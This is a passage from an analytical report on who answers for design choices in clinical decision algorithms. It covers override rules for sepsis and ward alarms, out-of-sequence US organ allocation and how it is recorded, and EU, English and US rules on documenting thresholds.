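The threshold formula can be extended to show when overrides do more good than harm. Suppose a sepsis alert starts a course of tests and treatment unless a nurse stops it. As with the ward alarm, p is the patient's risk and r is B / H, the benefit of treating a true case divided by the harm of treating a false one. Let u be the chance that the nurse stops treatment for a patient without sepsis, and v the chance that the nurse stops it for a patient with sepsis. On average, overrides avoid harm of (1 − p) × u × H and lose benefit of p × v × B. They help when

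u / v > r × p / (1 − p).

With r = 9, the alert's threshold is 10%. For a patient at that threshold, the right-hand side is 1, so a nurse only has to do better than chance. The right-hand side rises to 3 at a risk of 25% and to 9 at 50%, where the nurse must be more than nine times as likely to stop treatment for a patient without sepsis as for a patient with it.

A single override rule for every alert is therefore hard to justify. A hospital could reasonably let nurses dismiss alerts just above the threshold on their own judgement and require a second opinion when the score is very high. This assumes that the scores are calibrated for the patient. If the system overstates the risk for people with leukaemia, a nurse needs less skill to do good by overriding their alerts than the score suggests.

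### Wide or narrow discretion

The first argument for wide discretion is that clinicians can notice things the software has no data on. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of racial bias in care-management software described earlier, told Scientific American that records leave out how patients walk and answer questions. Some evidence suggests that nurses pick up such signs. Researchers at Columbia University built a model called Concern that predicts deterioration from how often nurses check on a patient and how they do it. Becker's Hospital Review reports that in initial results the model gave warning five to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods. This shows that nurses' worry helps predict deterioration, but not that nurses are usually right when they disagree with an alarm.

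Systems can also get worse after a hospital installs them. Saleem and colleagues cite a tool for COVID-19 admissions whose two models had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.89 in development and 0.85 and 0.80 in live use. Staff who are free to overrule such a tool can limit the damage until somebody fixes it.

The main argument against letting clinicians overrule the system freely is that the quality of the decision then depends on the individual clinician. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Lansing, Michigan, has noticed that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Under free discretion, two similar patients may get different care because one had a confident nurse, or because a nurse was biased. Requiring a reason or a second signature for an override makes such differences easier to find, and a second signature may prevent some of them.

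Neither argument holds in every case, and much depends on who would be harmed by a mistaken override. When Hart refused to give fluids, the risk fell on the woman in front of him, and a doctor could check the decision within minutes. When a triage nurse moves one patient up the queue, somebody else waits longer and is not there to object. The same is true, with higher stakes, when a surgeon passes over the next person in an organ ranking. The case for a recorded reason and an independent check is much stronger when the risk falls on someone who is absent.

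Who may overrule the system should also depend on whether the override raises or lowers a patient's priority. If missing a sick patient is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to let any nurse call for help without permission and to ask for a second opinion before anyone cancels a high-risk alert. But where beds or ambulances are scarce, letting staff raise priorities without restriction can fill the top of the queue with patients who could have waited.

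### Who sets the rule in practice

Hospitals and insurers mostly write their own override rules, even where the law requires human oversight. Saleem and colleagues recommend that an institution using a decision system document its staff's right to override it and record who is accountable for it. They add that nobody should hold clinicians to a standard that assumes they understand the model.

A written rule would not have been enough in the disputes above. At Hart's hospital, management said that AI doesn't supersede staff judgement, but a charge nurse treated an alert as an order. At naviHealth, if the reporting is right, whoever set the 1% target narrowed the coordinators' discretion more than the formal rule did. Anyone who decides how to discipline staff for overrides or measure their performance helps set the override rule, and should answer for that part of it.

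Staff can sometimes have a say before a hospital introduces a system. The union contract at UC Davis allowed Beebe, a union representative, to request a formal discussion with management before the hospital introduced the BioButton, a chest sensor that sent alerts about changes in vital signs. She says managers had few clear answers about how quickly nurses would have to respond. After a pilot of about a year, the hospital decided not to adopt the device because its alerts offered no clear advantage over the existing monitors.

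## How has US organ allocation separated valid from invalid overrides?

In 2024, the American organisations that collect donated organs skipped patients on the official ranking in 19% of transplants from deceased donors. That was six times as often as a few years earlier, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. Federal officials now judge these overrides mainly by who makes them. A transplant centre may depart from the ranking to keep a particular organ from being wasted, but the organisation that collected the organ may not. Officials have found it much harder to establish which overrides happened and whether they saved any organs.

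### The match run

For each donated organ, a computer ranks patients in a list known as the match run. The federal health department (HHS) explains that the ranking depends on medical urgency, distance and other rules. These rules are written policies, not machine learning. They are written by the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), whose members include procurement organisations and transplant centres. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), an HHS agency, oversees the OPTN. The country's 55 procurement organisations offer organs to patients in the order of the list, and each patient's transplant centre accepts or refuses on the patient's behalf.

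Each refusal takes time, and an organ deteriorates outside the body. Suppose 50 centres have refused a kidney from an elderly donor. The coordinator knows a surgeon who often accepts such kidneys, but the surgeon's patient is 200 places further down the list. Phoning the surgeon may save the kidney, but it skips 199 patients, one of whom might have accepted.

Procurement organisations also skip patients because of bad weather, long journeys, late refusals or limited operating-room time. Favouritism and convenience, which are harder to defend, explain part of the increase, according to New York Times reporting cited by Becker's. HRSA (2025) mentions a procurement organisation whose chief executive had business ties with a local transplant centre. In November 2024, members of the OPTN committee that enforces policy said they were concerned about how many organs went to that centre out of sequence,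 but HRSA reports no finding of wrongdoing.

### Does skipping save organs?

Henson, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024*, found that out-of-sequence allocation of livers rose from 5% to 18% between 2019 and 2024. The rate ranged from 2% to 39% among procurement organisations and from 0% to 55% among transplant centres. Procurement organisations also began to skip patients earlier in the process. This suggests that they were not skipping patients only as a last resort, although coordinators may have learned to recognise hard-to-place livers sooner.

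Henson and colleagues found no correlation between how often organisations allocated livers out of sequence and how many usable organs they got from their donors. A correlation would be expected if the practice rescued many livers. After adjustment, centres that took more livers out of sequence accepted a higher share of offers, but this may only be because coordinators phone the centres most likely to accept.

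The evidence on kidneys is similar. *HRSA Feedback on the OPTN's Proposed AOOS Remediation Plan* (Lynch, 2025; AOOS stands for "allocation out of sequence") cites a study by Mohan and colleagues that found no associated change in the share of kidneys discarded by procurement organisations that increased their skipping between 2020 and 2023. HRSA's *Staying Compliant* adds that organ non-use has risen nationally along with skipping, and that organisations with high rates of one tend to have high rates of the other.

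That last comparison is weak evidence against skipping, because some organisations handle more hard-to-place organs. OPTN (2025) cites research in which the organisations that skipped most also had more low-quality kidneys. In an invented example, organisations A and B each have 100 kidneys, of which 20 are hard to place at A and 40 at B. A never skips anyone and wastes half of its 20, which is ten. B skips, which cuts its waste from half of its 40 to two-fifths, or from 20 kidneys to 16. B skips more and wastes more than A, yet skipping saved four kidneys. Mohan and colleagues partly avoid this problem by following changes within organisations over time, but no comparison of whole organisations can show what would have happened to a particular kidney.

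Even with better evidence on waste, someone would have to judge how bad it is to waste an organ compared with passing over a patient who would have taken it. If waste is r times as bad and skipping is certain to place the organ, the alarm formula, 1 / (1 + r), also gives the risk of waste above which skipping does more good than harm. If r is 4, skipping is justified once the risk exceeds 20%. If r is 2, the risk must exceed 33%. The harm of passing someone over includes the damage to other patients' trust in the list. In its letter *Out-of-Sequence Organ Allocations* (2025), Dialysis Patient Citizens, a group of about 35,000 kidney patients and relatives, expresses concern about the growth in skipping.

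### Who may depart from the list

A federal regulation allows a transplant programme to give an organ to "any medically suitable candidate" if the organ would otherwise go unused. In a February 2025 directive, HRSA told the OPTN that this "wastage" provision does not give procurement organisations the same authority. In the clearest valid case, an organ has reached a centre, the intended recipient turns out to be unable to use it, and the centre transplants it into someone else. The centre must then justify its decision by reporting the circumstances of that particular organ, rather than citing a general wish to avoid waste.

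HRSA ordered the OPTN to improve its definitions, produce a compliance plan, publish details of any approved experiments with faster placement, and propose a way to show the public how often patients are skipped. Existing OPTN policy did not define an "offer", and some coordinators were apparently offering organs by text message or personal phone, so neither HRSA nor the OPTN could check what they had done.

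OPTN replied in March with a defence of skipping and a plan. Its operations committee described the practice as an attempt to avoid wasting organs in a system poorly equipped for increasingly complex donors. The committee also complained of conflicting pressure from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), another federal agency, which encourages procurement organisations to pursue marginal donors. When some commenters objected that organisations could run out of time to place an organ, CMS pointed to the wastage provision. But CMS, too, described the provision as giving power to transplant programmes, so its answer did not permit procurement organisations to skip anyone.

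The OPTN proposed to write criteria for when patients could be skipped, perhaps based on how far down the list the organ had been offered or how long it had been in cold storage. It estimated this would take 19 to 36 months. It also wanted to publish an ethical analysis that its ethics committee had already completed.

In July, Lynch, who headed HRSA's organ transplant branch, removed the ethics paper from the plan because HRSA had already commented on it elsewhere. He told the OPTN to hold off on further changes to expedited placement until it could show how they would interact with widespread non-compliance. The OPTN had also proposed a threshold for use of the catch-all bypass code, above which its enforcement committee would review an organisation. Lynch answered that there should be "no acceptable threshold for non-compliance". But there were too many cases to review one by one, so HRSA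 had already told the committee to look first for patterns at each organisation.

### Counting the overrides

To find those patterns, the OPTN needed a definition that a computer could apply. HRSA (2025) demanded one in May, noting that use of "Other, specify" codes had risen from about 10% of match runs at the beginning of 2021 to more than 30% a year later. Such a code records that a patient did not get the organ, but the reason appears only in free text.

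An OPTN working group replied on 3 June. OPTN (2025) changed the definition of out-of-sequence allocation, which had covered only organs "offered, accepted, and transplanted" out of sequence, by replacing "and" with "or". The definition now includes organs that a coordinator offers to someone further down the list but that nobody transplants. Without these cases, nobody can tell how often skipping patients fails to save an organ.

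The working group proposed to count an allocation as out of sequence if the match run contained any of five bypass codes.

| Code | Recorded reason for skipping a patient | Problem the working group noted |
|---|---|---|
| 799 | Other | A catch-all that organisations use inconsistently |
| 861 | Transport, distance or weather | Justifications are free text, which is hard to analyse |
| 862 | Urgent need to place the organ | The same |
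| 863 | An attempt at expedited placement | Staff sometimes use it where 861 or 862 would fit better |
| 887 | Expedited placement through the official workflow | The software enters it, not the procurement organisation |

By definition, an out-of-sequence allocation breaks OPTN policy, but the count relies on codes that show only that someone skipped a patient. The working group warned that some skips are consistent with policy, and the March plan describes an innocent use of code 799. If the computer generates a second match run for the same organ, staff may use the code to pass over patients who refused it the first time.

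On 6 June, HRSA (2025) accepted the proposal anyway. It reasoned that procurement organisations enter the codes and have no authority under the wastage provision, so valid uses of that provision should not affect the count. This addresses the main concern, but not repeated match runs. In May, HRSA had cited a method by Tucker and colleagues that also required the skip to come before the accepted offer on the list. Under that method, a catch-all code counted only if the free text contained a term such as "expedited" or "open offer".

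The correspondence does at least make it possible to name who did what.

| Task | Who did it, or does it |
|---|---|
| Interpreting the wastage provision | The health department's lawyers |
| Proposing the definition | An OPTN working group that included patient representatives |
| Approving the definition | HRSA, in a letter signed by Suma Nair |
| Publishing the counts | HRSA, on a public dashboard |
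| Enforcing the policy | The OPTN's Membership and Professional Standards Committee |

In August, the OPTN told procurement organisations to follow the match run unless an approved exception applied, and said that no exceptions for expedited placement were then approved. *Staying Compliant with OPTN Allocation Policy* (The Alliance, 2025) reproduces this guidance. The dashboard went live on 27 August and showed that 15.2% of allocations in June had been out of sequence. That is lower than the 19% for 2024, but the 2024 figure is a share of a year's transplants, so the two are not directly comparable.

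Even the dataset behind such figures depends on design choices. When HRSA asked the OPTN's contractor to write database queries for a shared dataset, the drafts built in answers to several questions that no one had discussed, including which match run counts when an organ appears on more than one, whether to include a run that produced offers but no acceptance, and how to count a transplant of several organs. Lynch (2025), in *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets*, sent these questions back to the OPTN so that its board and committees could decide them openly.

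### When "yes" becomes "no"

In October 2025, Mid-America Transplant, a procurement organisation, told the OPTN about a practice called an "open offer". A transplant centre accepts an organ for one patient, then decides to give it to a backup patient at the same centre. The procurement organisation typically then changes the first patient's "yes" to "no" in the OPTN's computer system.

HRSA (2025) explained in December that the final record shows a refusal where there was an acceptance. The record also omits that the backup patient never received an offer and that the centre reassigned the organ after accepting it. HRSA had heard similar reports from other OPTN members. In the raw data it found further changes, including acceptances and refusals that later became bypasses, and refusals that became acceptances. The final match run keeps only the latest response for each patient, so an analyst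 who relies on it cannot see these changes.

An open offer may be valid. If the first patient developed an infection on the way to surgery, giving the organ to someone else could be what the wastage provision is for. It would be much harder to justify if the surgeon just preferred the backup patient. After the change from "yes" to "no", both cases look like an ordinary refusal and acceptance. Neither needs a bypass code, so the official count could miss both.

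The altered records can also make the count too high, since a response later changed to a bypass may look like a skip that never happened. HRSA called its findings preliminary and did not estimate how many records were affected, so there is no basis for discarding all the figures. But a fall in the official rate could mean that procurement organisations are following the list more often, or that they are recording their departures differently. HRSA had foreseen the second possibility in June, when it warned the OPTN to watch for non-compliance outside the five codes.

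### New rules in 2026

HRSA had the OPTN set up a working group to repair the system. OPTN's *AOOS Workgroup Membership Roster* lists the chief executive of Mid-America Transplant as a vice chair, so one of the group's leaders knows how open offers work and runs the kind of organisation the group is trying to regulate. By January 2026 the group had drafted a definition of an offer, a faster pathway for hard-to-place kidneys and compliance measures, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026).

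Under the draft definition, a valid offer would go through the OPTN's computer system, name a specific donor and patient, and carry a time stamp. The kidney pathway would set thresholds for which kidneys qualify and limit how long centres have to decide. OPTN (2026) reports that the board also discussed letting several centres consider a kidney at once, with the match run still determining who gets it. The kidney would go to the highest-ranked patient whose centre accepts. If ten centres each take an hour to answer, asking them in turn could take ten hours, while asking them together would take one. Simultaneous offers would therefore remove much of the conflict between speed and fairness, although centres would spend more time assessing organs that go to someone else.

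HRSA has also developed compliance reports for all 55 procurement organisations. The sample report gives the number of hospitals that had received an offer before the first skip, how far down the list the skipping began, and the quality of the kidneys involved. Readers can use these measures to distinguish an organisation that skips after dozens of refusals from one that skips almost immediately. But the measures use the same data as the dashboard, so they share its weaknesses.

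In April, OPTN (2026) reported that early data showed less skipping since 2025. Not all patient groups have welcomed the campaign. In February, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) argued that skipping in lung allocation had "largely resolved itself" and complained that officials appeared to have overridden the unanimous recommendations of the OPTN's lung committee. It asked the officials to explain how expert advice and clinical evidence had informed their decision.

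Progress on the rules has been slow. On 20 August 2026, 18 months after HRSA first asked for a definition, the board was due to discuss the offer policy ahead of a vote to send it out for public comment in September (OPTN, 2026). The OPTN had earlier estimated one or two months for comment, two more to reach the board and at least three to put a policy into effect, which would take the process into 2027.

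Outsiders also cannot easily judge how the OPTN enforces its existing rules. The responsible committee has met only in closed session since November 2025, and HRSA says summaries are therefore not available to the public. The committee may have good reasons to discuss individual cases in private, but a skipped patient cannot learn from its published work which justifications for skipping a patient it accepts.

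### Britain's appeals panel

The UK's National Appeals Panel, set up in 2011, is a standing body that decides whether patients who fall outside the usual criteria may join the liver transplant waiting list. It considers each case before any particular organ is available. An appeal needs four votes to succeed, and each of the seven liver transplant centres has one vote, except the centre making the appeal.

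Under its published grounds for approval, the panel looks for a better than even chance of surviving five years with an acceptable quality of life. It also looks for either a risk of death above 9% within a year without a transplant or a poor quality of life that treatment has failed to improve. The panel normally decides within five working days. For "super-urgent" patients, who may die within days, the centres must respond within 12 hours.

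The panel received 149 appeals between 2011 and 2020. It approved 128 (86%) and declined 19, and centres withdrew the other two. It approved 93% of super-urgent appeals for adults and 80% of the others. Most of the refusals involved cancer. Of the 118 adults whose appeals it approved, 95 received a transplant. Of those 95, 98% survived for a year and 90% for five years. All ten appeals for children succeeded, and nine of the children received a liver.

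These survival rates are slightly better than the national figures of about 95% and 83% for adults having a planned first transplant. That suggests the panel was not giving livers to patients with little chance of survival, though the group was small and its median age was only 39. The results are weaker evidence about the refusals, because nobody can know how long those 19 patients would have lived with a transplant. A high approval rate may also mean that centres appeal only when they expect to win.

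Most approved patients join the ordinary list under the usual allocation rules, and only the super-urgent get priority. A patient further down may still miss out on a liver as a result, but doctors from other centres have considered the exception first.

The American system could not copy this arrangement unchanged for organs already in transit. The British panel handled about 15 appeals a year, and even its 12-hour limit would be too slow for many decisions about a deteriorating organ. Under the proposed kidney pathway, a committee would instead set the grounds for an exception in advance, so that coordinators could apply them in the middle of the night.

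## What do laws and standards require, and of whom?

From August 2028, European law will require the makers of most medical AI to write down what their systems optimise for. Neither that law nor its main English and American counterparts requires them to name the person or committee who chose it. Many of these rules do require an individual to do a related task, such as signing a test report, checking safety paperwork or supervising the software in use. Someone who wants to question a design choice needs a record of it, the name of whoever made it and permission to read the record, but few of the rules provide more than one of these.

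### The AI Act and the maker of a system

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on providers and deployers. In *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, Khan and Saeed (2026) define the provider as whoever develops a system or markets it under their own name, and the deployer as whoever uses it professionally. For the ward alarm, the provider is the supplier and the deployer is the hospital. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A medical system can be high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess, or if Annex III of the Act lists its use. Annex III includes software that ranks emergency calls or triages emergency patients.

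The provider of a high-risk system must keep a technical file. *Annex IV*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the file to include "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the "key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". The ward alarm's supplier would have to record that it trained the model to predict death or transfer to intensive care, and why. Under the same duty, the vendor of the American care-management software would have had to explain why it chose to predict cost.

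The duty to record trade-offs covers only those in the technical solutions that a provider adopts to comply with the Act's own requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. A provider that chose a less accurate model because staff could understand it better would clearly have to record that trade-off. A provider that accepted nine false alarms for each true case could argue that its threshold was a clinical setting unrelated to compliance. An inspector could answer that the threshold is a key design choice, so the provider must give the rationale for it anyway. The inspector's reading seems better, but no court can test it until the duty applies.

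Annex IV requires "the responsible persons" to date and sign test reports, but nobody has to sign the design choices. Article 17 of the Act, whose 2024 text appears in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*, requires an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for each part of the quality system, including design control. A provider could probably satisfy it by making its head of engineering responsible for design control, even if that person did not know about the threshold. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who judges.

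The provider must keep the file for ten years and show it to national authorities on request. The private bodies that certify devices also see it. The hospital gets instructions for use, which cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks but need not explain the choice of objective. Patients have no right to the file. For most Annex III systems, a person significantly affected by a decision based on the system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in that decision, but the explanation need not include the provider's reasons for the design.

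### The hospital as deployer

Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that these people can disregard or reverse its output. Khan and Saeed read the logging duty as covering overrides when the system is medical, which is sensible, but the Act's logging article doesn't mention overrides.

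Article 26 therefore requires a hospital to decide which individuals will supervise the ward alarm, but not to record who set the threshold or why. For example, the supplier's file might justify a range of 5% to 15%, and someone at the hospital could pick 10% from a menu without having to document the choice. Michigan similarly chose its sepsis alarm threshold from a range that Epic suggested.

The Act does not allocate liability, but Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, argue that its oversight duty affects who is liable. If a clinic asks its doctors only to review a system's output, and gives each doctor more patients because reviewing is quicker, they may have too little time to disagree with the software. The legal duty to oversee it could then put them in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where people are blamed for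 failures they had little control over.

Public bodies and private providers of public services, including some hospitals, will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using most Annex III systems and notify the regulator of the results. An emergency triage system needs this assessment, but the ward alarm does not because it is high-risk only as a device.

A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and must keep its own technical file. In that case, a 2026 amendment generally requires the original supplier to share technical documentation and known failure modes with the hospital. The hospital therefore has a stronger legal claim to the supplier's documents than one that only uses the system.

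### Dates, devices and older methods

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and on 2 August 2028 for devices.

Even then, older systems will be exempt for a time. If a supplier sells the first copy of an alarm in July 2028, it can go on selling identical copies to private hospitals for years without meeting the new requirements. A significant change to the design ends this exemption, but the Omnibus does not specify whether a new threshold counts as one. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, and this deadline should apply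 to many public hospitals.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act under which most of its requirements would no longer have applied to them directly. Parliament and the Council rejected the move in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, so devices remain fully covered. But by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, and it may limit the matching duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the Act, which include the technical file and the accountability framework. Device law has its own documentation rules, but they do not expressly require a record of what software optimises for. If the Commission treats the two sets of documents as equivalent, the clearest duty to record an objective could disappear for the systems discussed here. The Commission's power to limit duties does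 not extend to the deployer's duties in Article 26.

A separate reform of device law is under way. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that Parliament would vote on it in December. EU governments have agreed on a negotiating position that would streamline the rules for devices that use AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026). Parliament and the governments still have to negotiate, so the rules for medical AI could change again before August 2028.

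The Act may not cover the older statistical methods. It defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Commission guidelines from February 2025 place some well-established methods outside that definition, and mention linear and logistic regression. Kaiser's ward alarm is a logistic regression, so a European hospital using a similar model might have no AI Act file to consult, even though setting the alarm threshold would involve the same value judgement as it would with a neural network. Rule-based software is not automatically exempt, since the Omnibus lists expert systems and systems based on "search and optimisation" among the technologies that certifying bodies may assess.

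### The compliance officer and the risk policy

Device law covers medical software whether or not it uses AI. Article 15 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation, requires manufacturers to have at least one "person responsible for regulatory compliance" with expertise in medical devices. According to BSI's *Person responsible for regulatory compliance (PRRC)*, regulators wanted an identified individual to ensure that released devices comply and that the company monitors them afterwards. BSI's *Have you identified your person responsible for regulatory compliance?* explains that this person's duties include ensuring that someone checks each device against the company's quality system before release and that the technical documents are up to date.

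The officer is a named person with real duties, but those duties concern compliance. The officer could confirm that the ward alarm's file is complete without judging whether one true case is worth nine false alarms. The pending reform would also weaken the role. According to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*, the Commission wants to remove the detailed qualifications for the post and relax the requirement that smaller firms have such a person continuously available.

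ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, addresses the value judgement more directly, by assigning the decision about how much risk to accept to people with the authority to make it. It requires a manufacturer's top management to define and document a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and each product's risk plan must include criteria based on that policy. The standard is formally voluntary, but manufacturers widely use it to show that they meet legal requirements.

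The policy may still limit missed patients without weighing them against false alarms, because the standard defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment. A missed patient fits that definition, but ten minutes of a nurse's time wasted on a false alarm does not, unless somebody is injured as a result. Suppose the supplier's policy allows one avoidable death for every 100,000 days that patients spend on the ward, and the alarm meets this limit at thresholds of both 5% and 10%. Management has then approved both thresholds, and somebody further down the company chooses between them.

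Another standard, ISO 13485, on quality management, requires device makers to document who has responsibility and authority for design, and to record the participants and date of each design review. If a review discussed the threshold, an inspector could find out who took part. That is the closest any of these instruments comes to identifying who answers for the threshold, although someone who attended the review did not necessarily make the decision. The record usually stays with the company, its auditors and its regulators.

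### England's clinical safety officers

In England, where the AI Act does not apply, the NHS has two standards for the safety of health software, which cover statistical scores as well as AI. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. Both require a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management. Both also require a hazard log and a safety case, which is a written argument that the software is safe enough to use.

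These standards fill part of the gap that the AI Act leaves between supplier and hospital, because they require each to have its own officer. If a hospital sets the ward alarm's threshold at 10%, its safety work should cover the patients whom that setting will miss. The log should also include the risk that nurses stop responding after too many false alarms. Staff can then see both sides of the trade-off in one document, along with the name of a clinician who reviewed it.

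The officer is responsible for the safety process, and top management authorises the deployment. Neither standard requires anyone to state how many false alarms a missed patient is worth, or to record who decided. An officer could correctly conclude that the hazards are acceptable at both 10% and 5%, and leave the choice between them to the project team. The manufacturer's safety case goes to the organisations that deploy the software. Patients would usually have to make a freedom of information request for the hospital's version, and exemptions may apply.

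NHS England has been reviewing both standards. Any replacement would need to cover the trade-off itself, as well as the hazards on each side, to establish who is responsible for the threshold.

### American rules on software, records and insurers

A 2016 American statute exempts some decision-support software for health professionals from medical device regulation. Software can qualify if it does not analyse medical images or signals and lets users review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the exemption in non-binding guidance, which it revised in January 2026. The revision relaxed the FDA's position on software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The FDA has treated alarms for urgent conditions such as sepsis as devices, partly because staff have no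 time to review the reasoning behind them.

For exempt software, the guidance recommends that makers describe the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the results of testing. A nurse could learn from this description how the ward alarm calculates a risk of 10%, but the description need not explain why the threshold for acting is 10%.

Makers of regulated devices must follow the FDA's quality rules. Until February 2026, these rules required a designated person to approve a device's design inputs and to sign and date the approval. If a company had listed an alarm's objective as a design input, that person would have had to sign for it. The FDA has since replaced that requirement with a rule based on ISO 13485, which still requires approval of design inputs but is less explicit about the signature.

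Since January 2025, a federal rule has required developers of certified electronic health record systems to give users 31 facts about the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's purpose, developer, training data, and measures of accuracy and fairness. The rule is unusual because it lets hospitals and their staff see this information, as well as the regulator. But the 31 facts do not include the reason for a threshold, and the developer named is normally a company rather than a person. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation. Without them, a hospital would have to negotiate for this information in its contract.

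Rules for insurers focus on individual decisions. Medicare Advantage plans must judge medical necessity from the patient's own circumstances, and a physician or other appropriate professional must review a denial based on medical necessity. Plans may use an algorithm to help, but may not let a prediction based on other patients replace that judgement. A similar California law for health insurers, in force since January 2025, allows only licensed professionals to deny care on medical grounds. It also lets state regulators inspect the software and requires insurers to review its performance periodically.

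These rules make a qualified person responsible for each denial. They don't require the insurer to name who chose what the software predicts or who decided how closely staff should follow it. UnitedHealth had to identify the people who designed and approved nH Predict only after patients sued and a court ordered it to.

### What liability adds after harm

A lawsuit can force an organisation to explain a choice that no regulator asked about. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but does not have to prove negligence. If the patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply,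 the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can rebut this. The AI Act's technical file would be an obvious document to request.

The directive is better suited to software that malfunctions than to software that works as designed but makes a questionable trade-off. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Suppose the ward alarm correctly estimates a patient's risk at 7%, sends no page because its threshold is 10%, and the patient dies. The court would have to decide how many missed patients are acceptable, which is the same value judgement as choosing the threshold. The directive is also aimed mainly at manufacturers. If the hospital chose 10% from a range that was safe as a whole, the supplier could argue that the product had no defect, and the patient's family might have to sue the hospital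 for negligence under national law.

English negligence law protects a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, provided that the opinion has a logical basis. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, quotes a leading 1997 judgment, which held that a reasonable view presupposes that experts have weighed the relative risks and benefits. If courts applied this test to the design of an alarm, a hospital that had compared false alarms with missed patients at several thresholds would have a good defence. A number that nobody had derived from anything, like MedROAD's 0.72, would be much harder to defend.

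Berz argues that existing case law lets courts draw adverse inferences when a party fails to keep or disclose information within its control. A defendant that could have preserved the explanation for a system's decision should not benefit from the system's opacity. With the ward alarm, if the hospital had no record of its design choices, a court might infer that it never weighed the risks. This gives hospitals and suppliers a reason to record those choices even where no regulation requires it. A cautious lawyer might still advise against writing down that one death is worth so many false alarms, because the claimant's lawyer would read it out in court, but having no record could also count against the hospital.

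An adverse inference helps only a patient who has suffered harm and brought a claim. It counts against the hospital or supplier as a whole, so the court need not find out who made the choice. The patient must also prove causation on the balance of probabilities, which is especially hard when the harm comes from a threshold.

In an invented example, 50 patients die over several years after scoring between 5% and 10% on the ward alarm. A lower threshold of 5% would have brought a nurse to all of them and saved about ten. But each family can show only a 20% chance that the lower threshold would have saved their relative, and the law ordinarily requires more than 50%. All 50 claims could fail, even if the hospital's records are perfect and its choice of threshold was careless.

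### Where a record falls short of a holder

A company lawyer could object that the AI Act already identifies who is responsible. The provider is a named legal body that controls the objective and must explain it to the authorities. If it breaches its duties, national regulators can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. An outsider may therefore not need to know which employee chose a given weight.

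This objection is partly right about the supplier's own choices. A company is easier to sue than an employee, and a rule that exposed junior engineers to blame would create another crumple zone. But the provider's duty is mainly to show that it has met the Act's requirements. An authority can penalise a missing rationale, but has no clear power to reject a well-documented exchange rate just because patients or nurses would have chosen another. The people most affected can't read the file, so they can't question the choice.

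The objection fails for choices the hospital makes, because a deployer has no general duty to record them. It also fails inside a large organisation. A regulator may accept "the company" as an answer, but a hospital that wants to lower the threshold needs to know which person or committee can approve the change.

The table answers the three questions for each instrument. "Choice" means an objective, weight, threshold or override rule.

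| Instrument | Must someone record the choice? | Must someone be named? | Who may see the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, provider (devices from August 2028) | Yes for the objective and key design choices; trade-offs only in part | The company, and signatories for test reports; nobody for the choice | Authorities and certifying bodies |
| EU AI Act, deployer | No general duty | People who oversee use | Authorities, for logs and some impact assessments |
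| EU Medical Device Regulation | Only as part of the general design file | A compliance officer | Authorities and certifying bodies |
| ISO 14971 | The policy and criteria for acceptable risk | Top management, for the policy | The company and its auditors or regulators |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 (England) | Hazards and the safety case, but not the exchange rate | A clinical safety officer on each side | Deploying organisations; others mostly on request |
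| FDA guidance on decision support | Recommends explaining the logic | No | Users |
| US rule on predictive tools in health records (removal proposed) | Purpose, data and performance, but not the reason for a threshold | The developer, usually a company | Users of the record system |
| US limits on algorithmic coverage decisions | No, though California requires reviews of performance | A qualified reviewer for each denial | State regulators, in California |
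| EU Product Liability Directive | No, but failing to disclose evidence can count against the company | The liable company | Claimants, by court order |
| English negligence law | No, but a missing record can count against the party that controlled it | The defendant | The parties, through disclosure |

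## How can a design choice be traced to whoever answers for it?

Suppose a patient collapses on a ward and the invented alarm never paged a nurse. A complete trace would explain why in five steps:

1. The output: the alarm scored the patient at 8% and sent no page.
2. The setting: it pages a nurse only at 10% or above.
3. The reason: somebody judged that catching one true case is worth nine false alarms.
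4. The approval: a named person or body accepted that reason on a known date.
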